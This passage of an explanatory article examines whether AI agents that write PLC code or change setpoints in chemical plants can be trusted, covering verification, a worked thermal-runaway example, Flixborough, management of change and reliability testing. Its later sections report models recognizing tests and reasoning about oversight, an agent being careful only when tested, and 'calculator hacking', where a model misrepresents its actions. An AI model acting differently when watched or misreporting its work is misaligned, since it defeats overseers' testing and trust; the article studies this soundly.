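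More elaborate checks also give wrong results. Chen and colleagues rebuilt Tu and colleagues' system using an older model, GPT-4o. The rebuilt system's checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the cycle-by-cycle comparison, and rejected 42 that passed it.

### Requirements, timing and hardware

People can write faulty specifications too. Tu and colleagues had to revise 53 of their 117 tasks, which came from the Agents4PLC benchmark. Some properties contained wrong numbers or contradicted each other. Others were tautologies, which are true of every program and so cannot reveal a fault. A specification can also omit a requirement. If nobody writes that the heater must stay off when the circulation pump has stopped, no checker will verify it.

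Timing errors can be brief enough to miss. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, a program for a motion-activated light updated its timer before reading the sensor, so the light came on one cycle late. The delay would hardly matter for a light, but it might for a machine press. Of 157 programs with behavioural faults, 34 would have passed a test that compared the outputs at every fifth cycle, and 98 would have passed one that compared only the final outputs.

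Even a cycle-by-cycle test typically uses a simulated clock. Suppose a program measures 30 seconds by counting 300 cycles of 0.1 seconds each. If other code on the controller slows each cycle to 0.15 seconds, the delay becomes 45 seconds. Engineers have to measure the delay on the actual controller.

A proof about a program also does not establish that the sensor signals are correct. If the heater's temperature sensor fails and never reports a high temperature, even the original program will let the tank overheat while satisfying the strict property. This is one reason to have a separate safety system with its own sensor.

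The code also depends on what the model knows about the equipment. Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, connected a language model to a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave it a list of signals, the labels and the existing code, but still had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran. An engineer could run the model's code on the machine's PLC after compiling it and confirming its deployment. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that code can compile without working correctly, so checking it requires tests with hardware or a review by experts.

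### Could agents be more predictable than programmers?

Some developers argue that formal methods can make agents predictable. In an interview with Mishra for the business site Verdict, Satya Nitta, chief executive of the AI company Emergence, called for pairing language models with mathematical methods that constrain their actions, including checks on the code they generate. Nitta's company sells this approach, and the interview includes no measurements of how well it works. The argument is still worth taking seriously. A stronger version is that agents could become more predictable than human programmers, who rarely prove anything about their code.

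Once a checker has proved that a program always switches the heater off in the next cycle, that property holds no matter who wrote the program. In that respect, verified code from an erratic agent is more predictable than unverified code from a careful engineer. Experience at CERN shows that manual review misses errors that a model checker can find.

But the assurance comes from the proof, and a human programmer can use the same checker. None of these studies gave programmers and agents the same tasks, so they do not show which would make fewer mistakes. An agent's main advantage is that it could reduce the work of verification enough to make it routine, by drafting formal properties, running the checker and repairing the code after each counterexample. Engineers would still need to approve the properties and keep the agent from changing them, but reviewing a sentence about the heater is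 much easier than reviewing a hundred lines of code.

Faster programming could also leave more time for this work. Tu and colleagues, who include employees of the robot maker KUKA and its parent Midea, say that internal projects reported cutting PLC development time by 45% on average. Kersting and Benndorf cite a 94% to 96% reduction in engineering effort for Spec2Control, a system that generates control logic as diagrams for controllers made by the industrial company ABB. It made 98.6% of the connections correctly in 65 test cases. Companies could use the saved time to write better specifications or to produce more code.

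Frequent code changes could cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate per change. Suppose a programmer changes a plant's logic four times a year, and each change has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous, undetected fault. An agent with verification has a 0.1% chance per change, but it rewrites the logic every night. The programmer introduces an average of 0.04 such faults a year and the agent about 0.37, roughly nine times as many. To benefit from the lower error rate, the plant would have to limit how often the agent changes the code, for instance by requiring each change to go through management of change, the formal review that plants use for alterations.

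## Agents that change operating conditions

By changing setpoints, an agent can take a process to temperatures, flows and mixtures that nobody considered when judging the plant safe, even if it never edits the control logic. Engineers may know from the log exactly what the agent did, for example that it raised the feed by 5% at 02:10, but the effect on the plant can be much harder to predict.

### Why a known command can have an unforeseen result

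Delay is one reason an agent's behaviour is hard to predict. If a tank takes 20 minutes to respond to a new heating setpoint, an agent that checks it every five minutes may raise the setpoint by 2°C, detect no effect and raise it again. By the time the tank starts to warm, the agent has raised the setpoint four times, by a total of 8°C instead of 2°C. A controller can allow for a known delay, but the delay varies with flow and with the amount of liquid in the tank.

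Units in a plant also affect each other. For example, hot vapour from one column often heats another. An agent that saves steam in the first column may leave the second short of heat, so the second column's controller opens its steam valve. The site then uses about as much steam as before, and the second column has less heating in reserve.

Many industrial processes respond nonlinearly, so doubling a change does not double its effect. Opening a cooling valve from 10% to 20% might cool a vessel a great deal, while opening it from 80% to 90% does almost nothing. An agent that has learned from changes made when the valve is nearly closed can badly misjudge the effect of the same change when it is nearly open.

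Equipment can have faults that nobody has noticed. A valve's position signal may read 60% open when the valve is stuck at 40%, or deposits may have built up inside a heat exchanger. The agent's command could then be wrong, even if it would be right for the plant as designed.

Human operators face these problems too, but they mostly stay close to settings they have used before, while an agent searching for savings has a reason to move away from them.

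### Two small changes to a cooled reactor

Some reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10°C rise. Cooling increases only linearly with temperature, according to a European Commission Joint Research Centre bulletin on runaway accidents. Above some temperature, the reaction therefore produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the temperature rises out of control.

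Imagine a reactor that produces 100 kW at 350 K (about 77°C), with the coolant already flowing as fast as it can. At temperature *T*, in kelvins, the heat produced and the heat removed, in kilowatts, are:

produced = 100 × 2^((*T* − 350)/10)

removed = 10 × (*T* − 340)

Cooling would remove no heat at 340 K, the coolant reference temperature. At 350 K the reactor produces 100 kW of heat and loses the same amount, so its temperature holds steady. If it warms by 1 K, it produces 107 kW but loses 110 kW, so it cools back down. Heat production and loss are also equal at 360 K, at 200 kW each, but that balance is unstable. If the reactor warms by 1 K from there, it produces 214 kW but loses only 210 kW, so it keeps getting hotter.

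Suppose an agent makes two changes. To raise output, it increases the feed, which produces 5% more heat at every temperature. To save electricity on chilling, it lets the coolant reference rise by 0.5 K.

| Heat production | Coolant reference | Temperature where the reactor settles | Temperature above which it runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 340 K | 350.0 K | 360.0 K |
| 5% higher | 340 K | 352.4 K | 356.7 K |
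| Normal | 340.5 K | 351.9 K | 358.4 K |
| 5% higher | 340.5 K | None | Any temperature |

Either change alone warms the reactor by about 2 K. With both changes, heat production exceeds cooling at every temperature. The gap is smallest at about 354.6 K, where it is 3.4 kW.

The runaway starts slowly. If it takes 4 megajoules to warm the contents by 1 K, which is typical of about two tonnes of an organic liquid, the temperature at first rises by 0.15 K a minute. An hour later it is rising by only 0.05 K a minute, so someone watching the trend might think the reactor is settling. The temperature takes about two hours to reach 360 K, another 16 minutes to reach 370 K and a further 3 minutes to reach 380 K. A real reaction would eventually run out of reactants, but the vessel might fail first.

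To find how much extra heat the reactor can tolerate, let production rise by a fraction *a* and call the coolant reference *T*c. At the limit, the two curves just touch, so they have the same height and the same slope:

(1 + *a*) × 100 × 2^((*T* − 350)/10) = 10 × (*T* − *T*c)

(1 + *a*) × 100 × 2^((*T* − 350)/10) × (ln 2)/10 = 10

The second equation gives a heat production of 100/ln 2, or 144.27 kW, at the touching point. The first then gives *T* − *T*c = 14.43 K. With the coolant reference at 340 K, the curves touch at 354.43 K, where the unaltered reaction would produce 135.91 kW. Dividing 144.27 by 135.91 gives 1.061, so the reactor can tolerate about 6.1% more heat production. With the reference at 340.5 K, the curves touch at 354.93 K, where the unaltered reaction would produce 140.71 kW, and the limit falls to about 2.5%.

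The same working gives a limit for any combination. If *d* is the number of kelvins by which the coolant reference has risen, the reactor has a steady state only if:

(1 + *a*) × 2^(*d*/10) ≤ 1.0615

The reactor tolerates up to 6.1% more heat, or a coolant reference up to 0.86 K warmer, if only one of them changes. An agent that obeyed separate limits of 5% and 0.5 K could still destroy the reactor, because each limit is safe alone but the two do not bound the combined effect. The engineer could instead give the agent the combined formula, with a margin. Separate limits can also work if they are tight enough. For instance, limits of 2.5% and 0.5 K together are just inside the boundary, but they rule out many safe settings.

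A hidden fault can move the boundary between safe operation and runaway. If deposits in the cooling system reduce the heat it removes by 4%, the tolerance for extra heat falls from 6.1% to 1.9%, even with the coolant at its usual temperature. The 5% increase that was safe when the equipment was clean then causes a runaway by itself. Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, present the same kind of curves and warn that a reactor operating close to the critical coolant temperature can run away after small changes in coolant temperature or heat transfer, including those caused by fouling.

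Few engineers would knowingly run a reactor with margins this thin. An agent told to save energy or raise output may bring it there.

### What a hazard study assumes

Before a hazardous plant starts up, a team of engineers and operators usually works through what could go wrong. One common method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team asks what would happen in each section of the plant if the flow, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended. It then checks whether the alarms, relief valves and interlocks would be enough. The team mostly considers one deviation at a time, because a plant with 50 variables would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to check.

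The US federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires such a study at plants that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals or about 4.5 tonnes of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The employer must also document safe upper and lower limits for "such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". A plant could document a combined limit, but a list with one range per variable would also meet this requirement, and in the reactor example that list would permit the runaway.

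A hazard study is valid only for the conditions its team assumed. If the team assumed a coolant reference of 340 K, its conclusion that 5% more heat is safe does not cover 340.5 K. The US rule requires a team to update the study at least every five years so that it matches the current process. An agent that changes a setpoint every five minutes would make more than 500,000 changes in that time.

### Flixborough

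Management of change is meant to keep a plant and its hazard study consistent. Its best-known lesson comes from Flixborough, England, where an explosion on 1 June 1974 destroyed a works that made a raw material for nylon. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), blamed a change to a well-designed plant, a "modification which destroyed its integrity".

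Hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure through a row of six reactors at the works. In late March staff found a crack about 6 feet long in the fifth reactor. The next day managers decided to remove it and join the fourth reactor to the sixth with a pipe. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. Workers drew it in chalk on the workshop floor. They checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and hold the pressure, but nobody calculated how the bent pipe would push on the flexible bellows at each end. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no one on site had the training to see the problem.

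The plant ran with this bypass for about two months. During start-ups, at least one technician would let the pressure reach about 9.2 kg/cm², above the normal 8.8, before venting it. This was harmless in the original plant because safety valves opened at 11. But staff had tested the bypass for leaks only up to 9, so they had no evidence that it could withstand the pressure at which the valves opened. On 1 June, the bypass burst under pressure and temperature that were, according to the inquiry, more severe than any it had been exposed to before. The modification had made an acceptable way of operating the plant dangerous, although nobody had changed the safety valves or the pressure limit.

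Some engineers dispute what triggered the failure. An article in The Chemical Engineer describes a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and vaporized, causing a sudden rise in pressure. In both accounts, the weak bypass gave way.

The crack in the reactor may be the more useful warning about agents. Mundy (2024) recalls in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that staff had earlier sprayed cooling water on the reactor to deal with a small leak. Nitrates from a treatment additive in the water corroded the steel until it cracked. Spraying water on a leak hardly looks like a modification, and Mundy doubts that even a formal review would have caught the danger unless the reviewers included both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the steel corrodes.

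### Reviewing a change every five minutes

The US rule on management of change, paragraph (l) of section 1910.119, requires written procedures for changes to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. For any other change, the procedures must require the employer to consider beforehand its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The employer must inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts, and update the plant's safety information where necessary.

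The paragraph does not mention setpoints. Plants commonly treat changes within the documented limits as ordinary operation and review only changes beyond them. This works reasonably well when operators keep to familiar settings, but an agent could make the 5% and 0.5 K changes without a review.

Staff cannot realistically review every change an agent makes. An agent that makes one change every five minutes makes 288 a day, which would take 144 hours to review at half an hour each. Staff would soon start approving changes without reading them. Mundy makes a similar point about ordinary plants, where people are tempted to bypass a process that is too slow.

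In emergencies, some companies let qualified staff make a shorter assessment immediately and carry out the full review at the first opportunity. Mundy describes this as a way to cover nights and weekends. It suits rare events but would be a poor default for an agent, because a review the next morning would be too late if a reactor ran away in two hours.

Staff can review the set of conditions the agent may use. For the reactor, a team might approve any combination for which (1 + *a*) × 2^(*d*/10) stays below 1.03, well short of the true limit of 1.0615. The agent could then move freely within that region, and a safety filter or similar software outside the agent would enforce the boundary. Any move beyond the region would need a full review. The team would have to measure changes from the conditions in the hazard study, not from the last setting. If the team only limited each move to 0.1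 K, an agent could exceed the reactor's 0.86 K tolerance in nine moves.

The agent itself also needs management of change, since a new model or a reworded instruction can alter which settings it chooses. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), an opinion piece by a process automation consultant, recommends change management for models and their data sources. It also warns that an AI under an attacker's influence could take steps that are each acceptable but unsafe in combination. This can also happen without an attacker, as the reactor shows.

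When a team approves an operating region in advance, it can set limits only on variables it has thought of. Flixborough's cracked reactor exposed this weakness, since a region defined by temperature and pressure would not have excluded nitrates in the spray water. The fewer things an agent can change, the more likely the team is to have thought of all of them.

### Experiments with language models in process control

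Published experiments give some idea of how well language models judge the effects of their own actions. These experiments used small laboratory rigs and simulations, with models that are now well behind the best.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, first tested whether language models could plan a route from a fault to normal operation. They generated 180 random state machines, each a map of 4 to 25 operating conditions and the permitted moves between them. Ordinary software checked each proposed route, and if it contained a forbidden move, the model got up to five more attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, though GPT-4o's first answer was wrong in up to 20% of cases, depending on the size of the map. Llama 3.2, a small open model, found a valid route only 30% of the time on the largest maps. It often repeated a rejected route after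 being told to avoid it.

The success of the two GPT models shows how much a reliable checker can contribute. But the checker had a map that specified exactly which moves were allowed, and a standard search algorithm would have solved every case. Plants are often harder to handle because nobody has a complete map of which actions are allowed.

The paper's second test used two small electric heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them to imitate a fault. The model had to hold the average temperature steady by setting the power of each heater. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger than that of a PID controller. In a simulation it was almost three times as large, and the other models did worse. The paper describes the performance as similar to PID, which overstates it.

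The model's errors in physics are more informative than its score. In one case it gave both heaters equal power even though one was already hotter. In others it ignored the heat they lost to the air, or calculated 30 seconds of warming in a single step. One set of predictions was 0.1 K too high after 3 seconds but 3.3 K too high after 30. An agent that plans this way mispredicts the results even of commands it issued itself.

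The model was also slow to decide, taking 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and once taking 73. The heaters stayed on during that time, so the temperatures no longer matched the readings the model was using, and it needed more attempts. In the simulation, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the process while the model worked. They acknowledge that the rig was small and slow and had a single target, and suggest that such agents might start as advisers.

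*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that respond to equipment faults. Two language-model agents chose a recovery plan and the commands to carry it out. The commands ran first on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant kept in step with its live data, and fixed rules checked the outcome before anything reached the process. If the agents found no acceptable plan in time, a safety system took over. Both test plants, a set of mixing tanks and a cooled reactor with three PID loops, were also simulated.

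| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure, clogging or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the reactor tests, the researchers counted a run as failed whenever the agents used up their attempts and the fallback took over, even if the plant stayed safe. They state in their discussion that GPT-4.1-mini had 100% success in all scenarios, but the model failed two of the fouling runs.

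In the tank runs with the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the plan required, then started the pump it was supposed to avoid. When the cooling valve stuck, six of its runs needed correction, and the feedback fixed none of them. Vyas and colleagues conclude that checking and retrying catches temporary mistakes but cannot compensate for a model's failure to understand the fault.

They also point out that a digital twin can test a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled. For the imaginary reactor with 4% of its cooling lost to deposits, a twin based on clean equipment would predict that the temperature settles at 352.4 K after a 5% rise in heat production, so the change that causes the runaway would pass the test. Because the plants in the study were simulations, the experiment could not show how often a twin's predictions would differ from a real plant's behaviour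 in this way.

The agents took 43 to 52 seconds on average in the reactor runs, which is fast enough to respond to a slow drift. If the imaginary reactor lost its cooling completely, it would heat from 350 K to 360 K in just under 5 minutes, after which restoring the cooling would no longer help. One recovery attempt would take about a sixth of that time. Vyas and colleagues rule out using their method for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

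### Several agents on one system

The two changes to the reactor could come from different agents. One might manage production and another the chilled water, each with its own target and limits. Both agents would have followed their own rules, but each might be unable to detect what the other had changed.

Agents can also overcorrect together. Take three batteries on one stretch of an electricity network, each run by an agent that tries to keep the voltage on target. Every minute, each agent makes the change that would remove 80% of the deviation if it acted alone. One agent by itself would cut a 1% deviation to 0.2% and then to 0.04%. Three acting at the same moment remove 240%, so the deviation changes sign and grows:

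deviation after *n* rounds = (1 − 3 × 0.8)ⁿ = (−1.4)ⁿ

As the three battery agents correct the voltage at the same time, it goes from 1% high to 1.4% low, then to 2.0% high and 2.7% low. If engineers limit each agent to shifting the voltage by one percentage point per round, the swings stop growing, but the voltage keeps alternating between 1.6% high and 1.4% low while the agents run, even though all three stay within their limits. The engineers could fix this by having the agents take turns, or by having each correct only 20% of the deviation. To do either, they would need to know that all three agents are there, which they may not if three companies own the batteries.

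The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how local rules can spread a failure across a grid, although AI had no part in it. Several power lines in Ohio had failed, shifting their load to the remaining lines. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when its readings indicate a fault, then cut off another major line. That line had no short circuit, but its high current and low voltage resembled one. Its load moved to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and most of the cascade was over within about seven minutes. Many of these relays operated as set, protecting their own lines but increasing the strain on the rest of the grid.

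Agents that can see the whole system and communicate might avoid such failures. Yokogawa's learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, for example, are designed to work together. But coordination has to cover every agent that can affect the shared equipment. A hazard study of one agent at a time would miss the problem, as separate limits did in the reactor. System-theoretic hazard analysis is better suited to finding it because it covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

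### When fixed settings are more dangerous

Changing a plant's settings can also make it safer, because other conditions change on their own. Suppose engineers fix the reactor's heat production at 5% above normal, which is safe with the coolant reference at 340 K. On a hot afternoon the reference drifts up to 340.5 K, and the reactor runs away although no person or agent has changed a setting. An agent that detected the warmer coolant and cut the extra heat from 5% to 2% would keep the reactor steady at about 353.5 K.

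In one of the fouling runs that Vyas and colleagues describe, the simulated reactor's temperature had passed the normal safety threshold and its cooling was already at maximum. A controller that could only adjust the cooling could have done nothing more. The agent reduced the feed, which lowered output somewhat but made the reaction give off less heat and brought the temperature back under control.

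An agent can often correct its own mistakes in the same way. After the two changes to the imaginary reactor, it could prevent the runaway by withdrawing the extra 5% within about 1 hour and 50 minutes. But it would have to recognize the danger while the temperature appears to be levelling off.

Adaptive control can also conceal a problem. As deposits build up in a cooling system, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further each week to keep the temperature on target. Operators who watch only the temperature will see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open. Reporting the remaining cooling capacity to both the operators and the agent would give the operators weeks of warning and the agent a signal to stop raising production.

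## What testing can and cannot show

An agent that adjusts a reactor may prevent some accidents and cause others. If dangerous failures happen every month, the plant's owner can estimate their rate by running the agent for a long time and counting them. In a hazardous plant, though, dangerous failures have to be so rare that a trial of practical length would probably contain none, even if the agent caused them at ten times the acceptable rate.

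### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on how often these failures may occur. Engineers use it to assign a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to each safety function, such as cutting off a boiler's fuel when the pressure is too high. Each level allows a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below it. A needless shutdown caused by a faulty pressure switch does not count as a dangerous failure.

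The standard has two scales for failure. The boiler's pressure switch acts only on demand and may go years without one, so the standard rates it by the chance that it fails when the pressure rises. Other functions work continuously, such as a controller that keeps a reaction from overheating. Any failure of these can lead directly to harm, so the standard rates them by their dangerous failures per hour.

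| Level | On demand: chance of failing when needed | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

An agent that changes setpoints day and night resembles a safety function operating in continuous mode. Few plants would rely on such an agent for safety, and a safety integrity level (SIL) describes a whole safety function, so "a SIL 2 agent" would be a misuse of the term. But the hourly failure rates specified for continuous mode show how reliable an agent would have to be if there were no other safeguard against an accident.

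### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes dangerous failures at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* hours without one is:

(1 − *λ*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*λn*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect trial, set this chance to 5%. Then *λn* = ln 20, which is 2.996, so:

*λ* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours of testing without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the trial. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below 3/*n*, because that also depends on what the engineer knew before the trial.

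An agent has to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 100,000 hours, the upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous mode. Showing a rate below one failure per ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, takes about 3,400 years. A single failure during a trial of *n* hours raises the upper bound on the hourly failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the SIL 1 trial would take 54 years instead of 34.

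Functions that act on demand are much easier to test. By the same rule, 3,000 successful responses show that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000. If engineers can stage a demand every ten minutes, the test takes about three weeks.

If the learned controller at Yokkaichi had run unchanged for every hour of four years without a dangerous failure, its record would show only that its dangerous failure rate was below one in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. SIL 1 requires a rate more than eight times lower.

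### Running many copies at once

Software is easy to copy, so engineers can collect hours faster by testing many copies together.

| Failure rate to be shown | 1 copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

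A hundred copies running for 125 days collect as many hours as one copy running for 34 years, but none of them encounters a second winter or a heat exchanger that has been fouling for five years. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so short runs can miss a rate that rises with age. The copies also have to face different conditions, because if all of them run through the same mild spring, they mostly repeat one test. Since plants are much harder to copy than agents, a trial with 10,000 copies would almost certainly use simulated plants.

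### The two 1993 papers

Testing for very rare failures was impractical even before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

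Butler and Finelli of NASA then examined two ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appears and use the increasing time between failures to forecast the repaired program's reliability. When they applied this method to records from an earlier experiment, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

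The other approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But confirming independence would take as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is less reason to expect independent failures from copies of one AI model than from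 programs written by separate teams.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect trial should lead someone to believe. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

If a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

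Debugging gives diminishing returns because the bugs that cause errors most often appear first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Evidence besides testing

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. They reject some engineers' reading of the earlier papers as proof that nobody can show a failure rate below some fixed number. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

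A supplier's record provides limited additional evidence that a new product will be reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the new product falls short. Following the development practices in IEC 61508 does not settle whether a product is reliable enough either. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what those practices show about a finished system's reliability.

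In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification and accurate reliability analysis are manageable only if engineers design the system for them, with few interacting parts. A pressure switch that cuts off the fuel can meet that condition, but an agent built on a large language model cannot.

Proof might replace testing for a small program. NASA engineers concluded that life-critical systems need formal methods because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. A proof can support the claim that a program has no relevant fault, which is easier to defend than the claim that it has a fault of a particular tiny size. But a proof can rest on a wrong description of the equipment, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

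The most useful response is to claim less reliability for the agent and rely on a separate shutdown system to prevent accidents. Suppose an agent has run for three years without triggering the shutdown system. By the rule of three, it triggers the system less than about once a year. If the shutdown system fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, accidents caused by the agent should happen less than once in 1,000 years. Showing the same rate by testing the agent alone would take 3,000 years. The calculation fails if the agent and the shutdown system share a sensor, or if the agent can cause a kind of emergency that the shutdown system wasn't designed to handle. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", but such a level is enough for an agent in this arrangement.

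### When the tested system keeps changing

Even a modest claim of reliability assumes that the agent in service is the one that was tested, and that it operates under similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that no method converts a result from one environment to the other. CISA lists a related problem, model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its new data no longer resemble its training data. Changes to a production process can cause this drift.

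Each update restarts the count of operating hours. If a supplier replaces the model every six months, a single copy runs for at most about 4,400 hours. Even a perfect record can then show only that the rate is below one dangerous failure in two months. Although the new version may be nearly the same as the old one, a small correction can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes. Engineers would need evidence that the update has not done so before carrying over hours from the old version.

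If an agent rewrites control logic every night, the count of failure-free hours starts again each day. A day without failures supports only the claim that the new program fails less than once every eight hours on average. Engineers could instead count the rewrites. If 300 in a row cause no trouble, that supports the claim that fewer than one in 100 introduces a fault that shows up within a day. This count would still miss faults that take a year to appear.

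### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classed at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

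That experiment measures whether a model can recognize a test, an ability that need not change how it behaves. But the researchers also looked for written reasoning about how the model was being overseen. They found it in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. They judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in conversations rebuilt from real ones.

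The rule of three assumes that an agent behaves the same way in the plant as in the test. If the agent is careful whenever it notices a test, a million test hours without a failure put no limit on its failure rate in the plant. It may recognize a simulated plant from details such as noiseless sensors or a pump that fails at exactly nine o'clock. Engineers can make the test harder to recognize by giving the agent live plant data while blocking its commands. When Williams and colleagues started their tests from real conversations, signs of test awareness were within 2.6 times their rate in real use.

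### Simulators as evidence

Tests that block an agent's commands cannot show what effects those commands would have had, so testing the effects requires a simulator or real equipment. CISA advises operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing, where rough simulations can be repeated quickly, then move to more realistic systems with real hardware connected, and only then test the agent further in production.

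Cheap computing makes it possible to simulate millions of hours. As Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, the doubt then moves to the test equipment, including whatever decides if a result was acceptable. Suppose a plant spends a fraction *q* of its time in conditions that the simulator does not reproduce. If the agent's failure rate is *r*s in the simulated conditions and *r*u in the others, its overall rate is:

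*r* = (1 − *q*) × *r*s + *q* × *r*u

If *q*, the share of operating hours spent in conditions the simulator omits, is 1%, and the agent fails once in 100 hours under those conditions, its overall failure rate is at least one in 10,000 hours. Thirty million simulated hours without a failure would suggest a rate a thousand times lower. More simulated hours cannot correct this error, because they would omit the same conditions. For example, a simulator that assumes clean equipment would miss the fouled reactor's runaway every time.

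OpenAI's study measured how much a mismatch between testing and real use can matter for software. The researchers took conversations with an older model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used these replies to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their worst prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the test set-up and the real service caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

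The researchers then tested coding agents, whose actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. One AI model imitated the replies of the agent's tools, and another tried to tell the imitation from a real run. At first, the second model mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could use the original code, records of earlier replies and read-only network services. Simulating a plant is harder, because the simulator must also calculate correctly how a vessel will respond to a command that nobody has given before.

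### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

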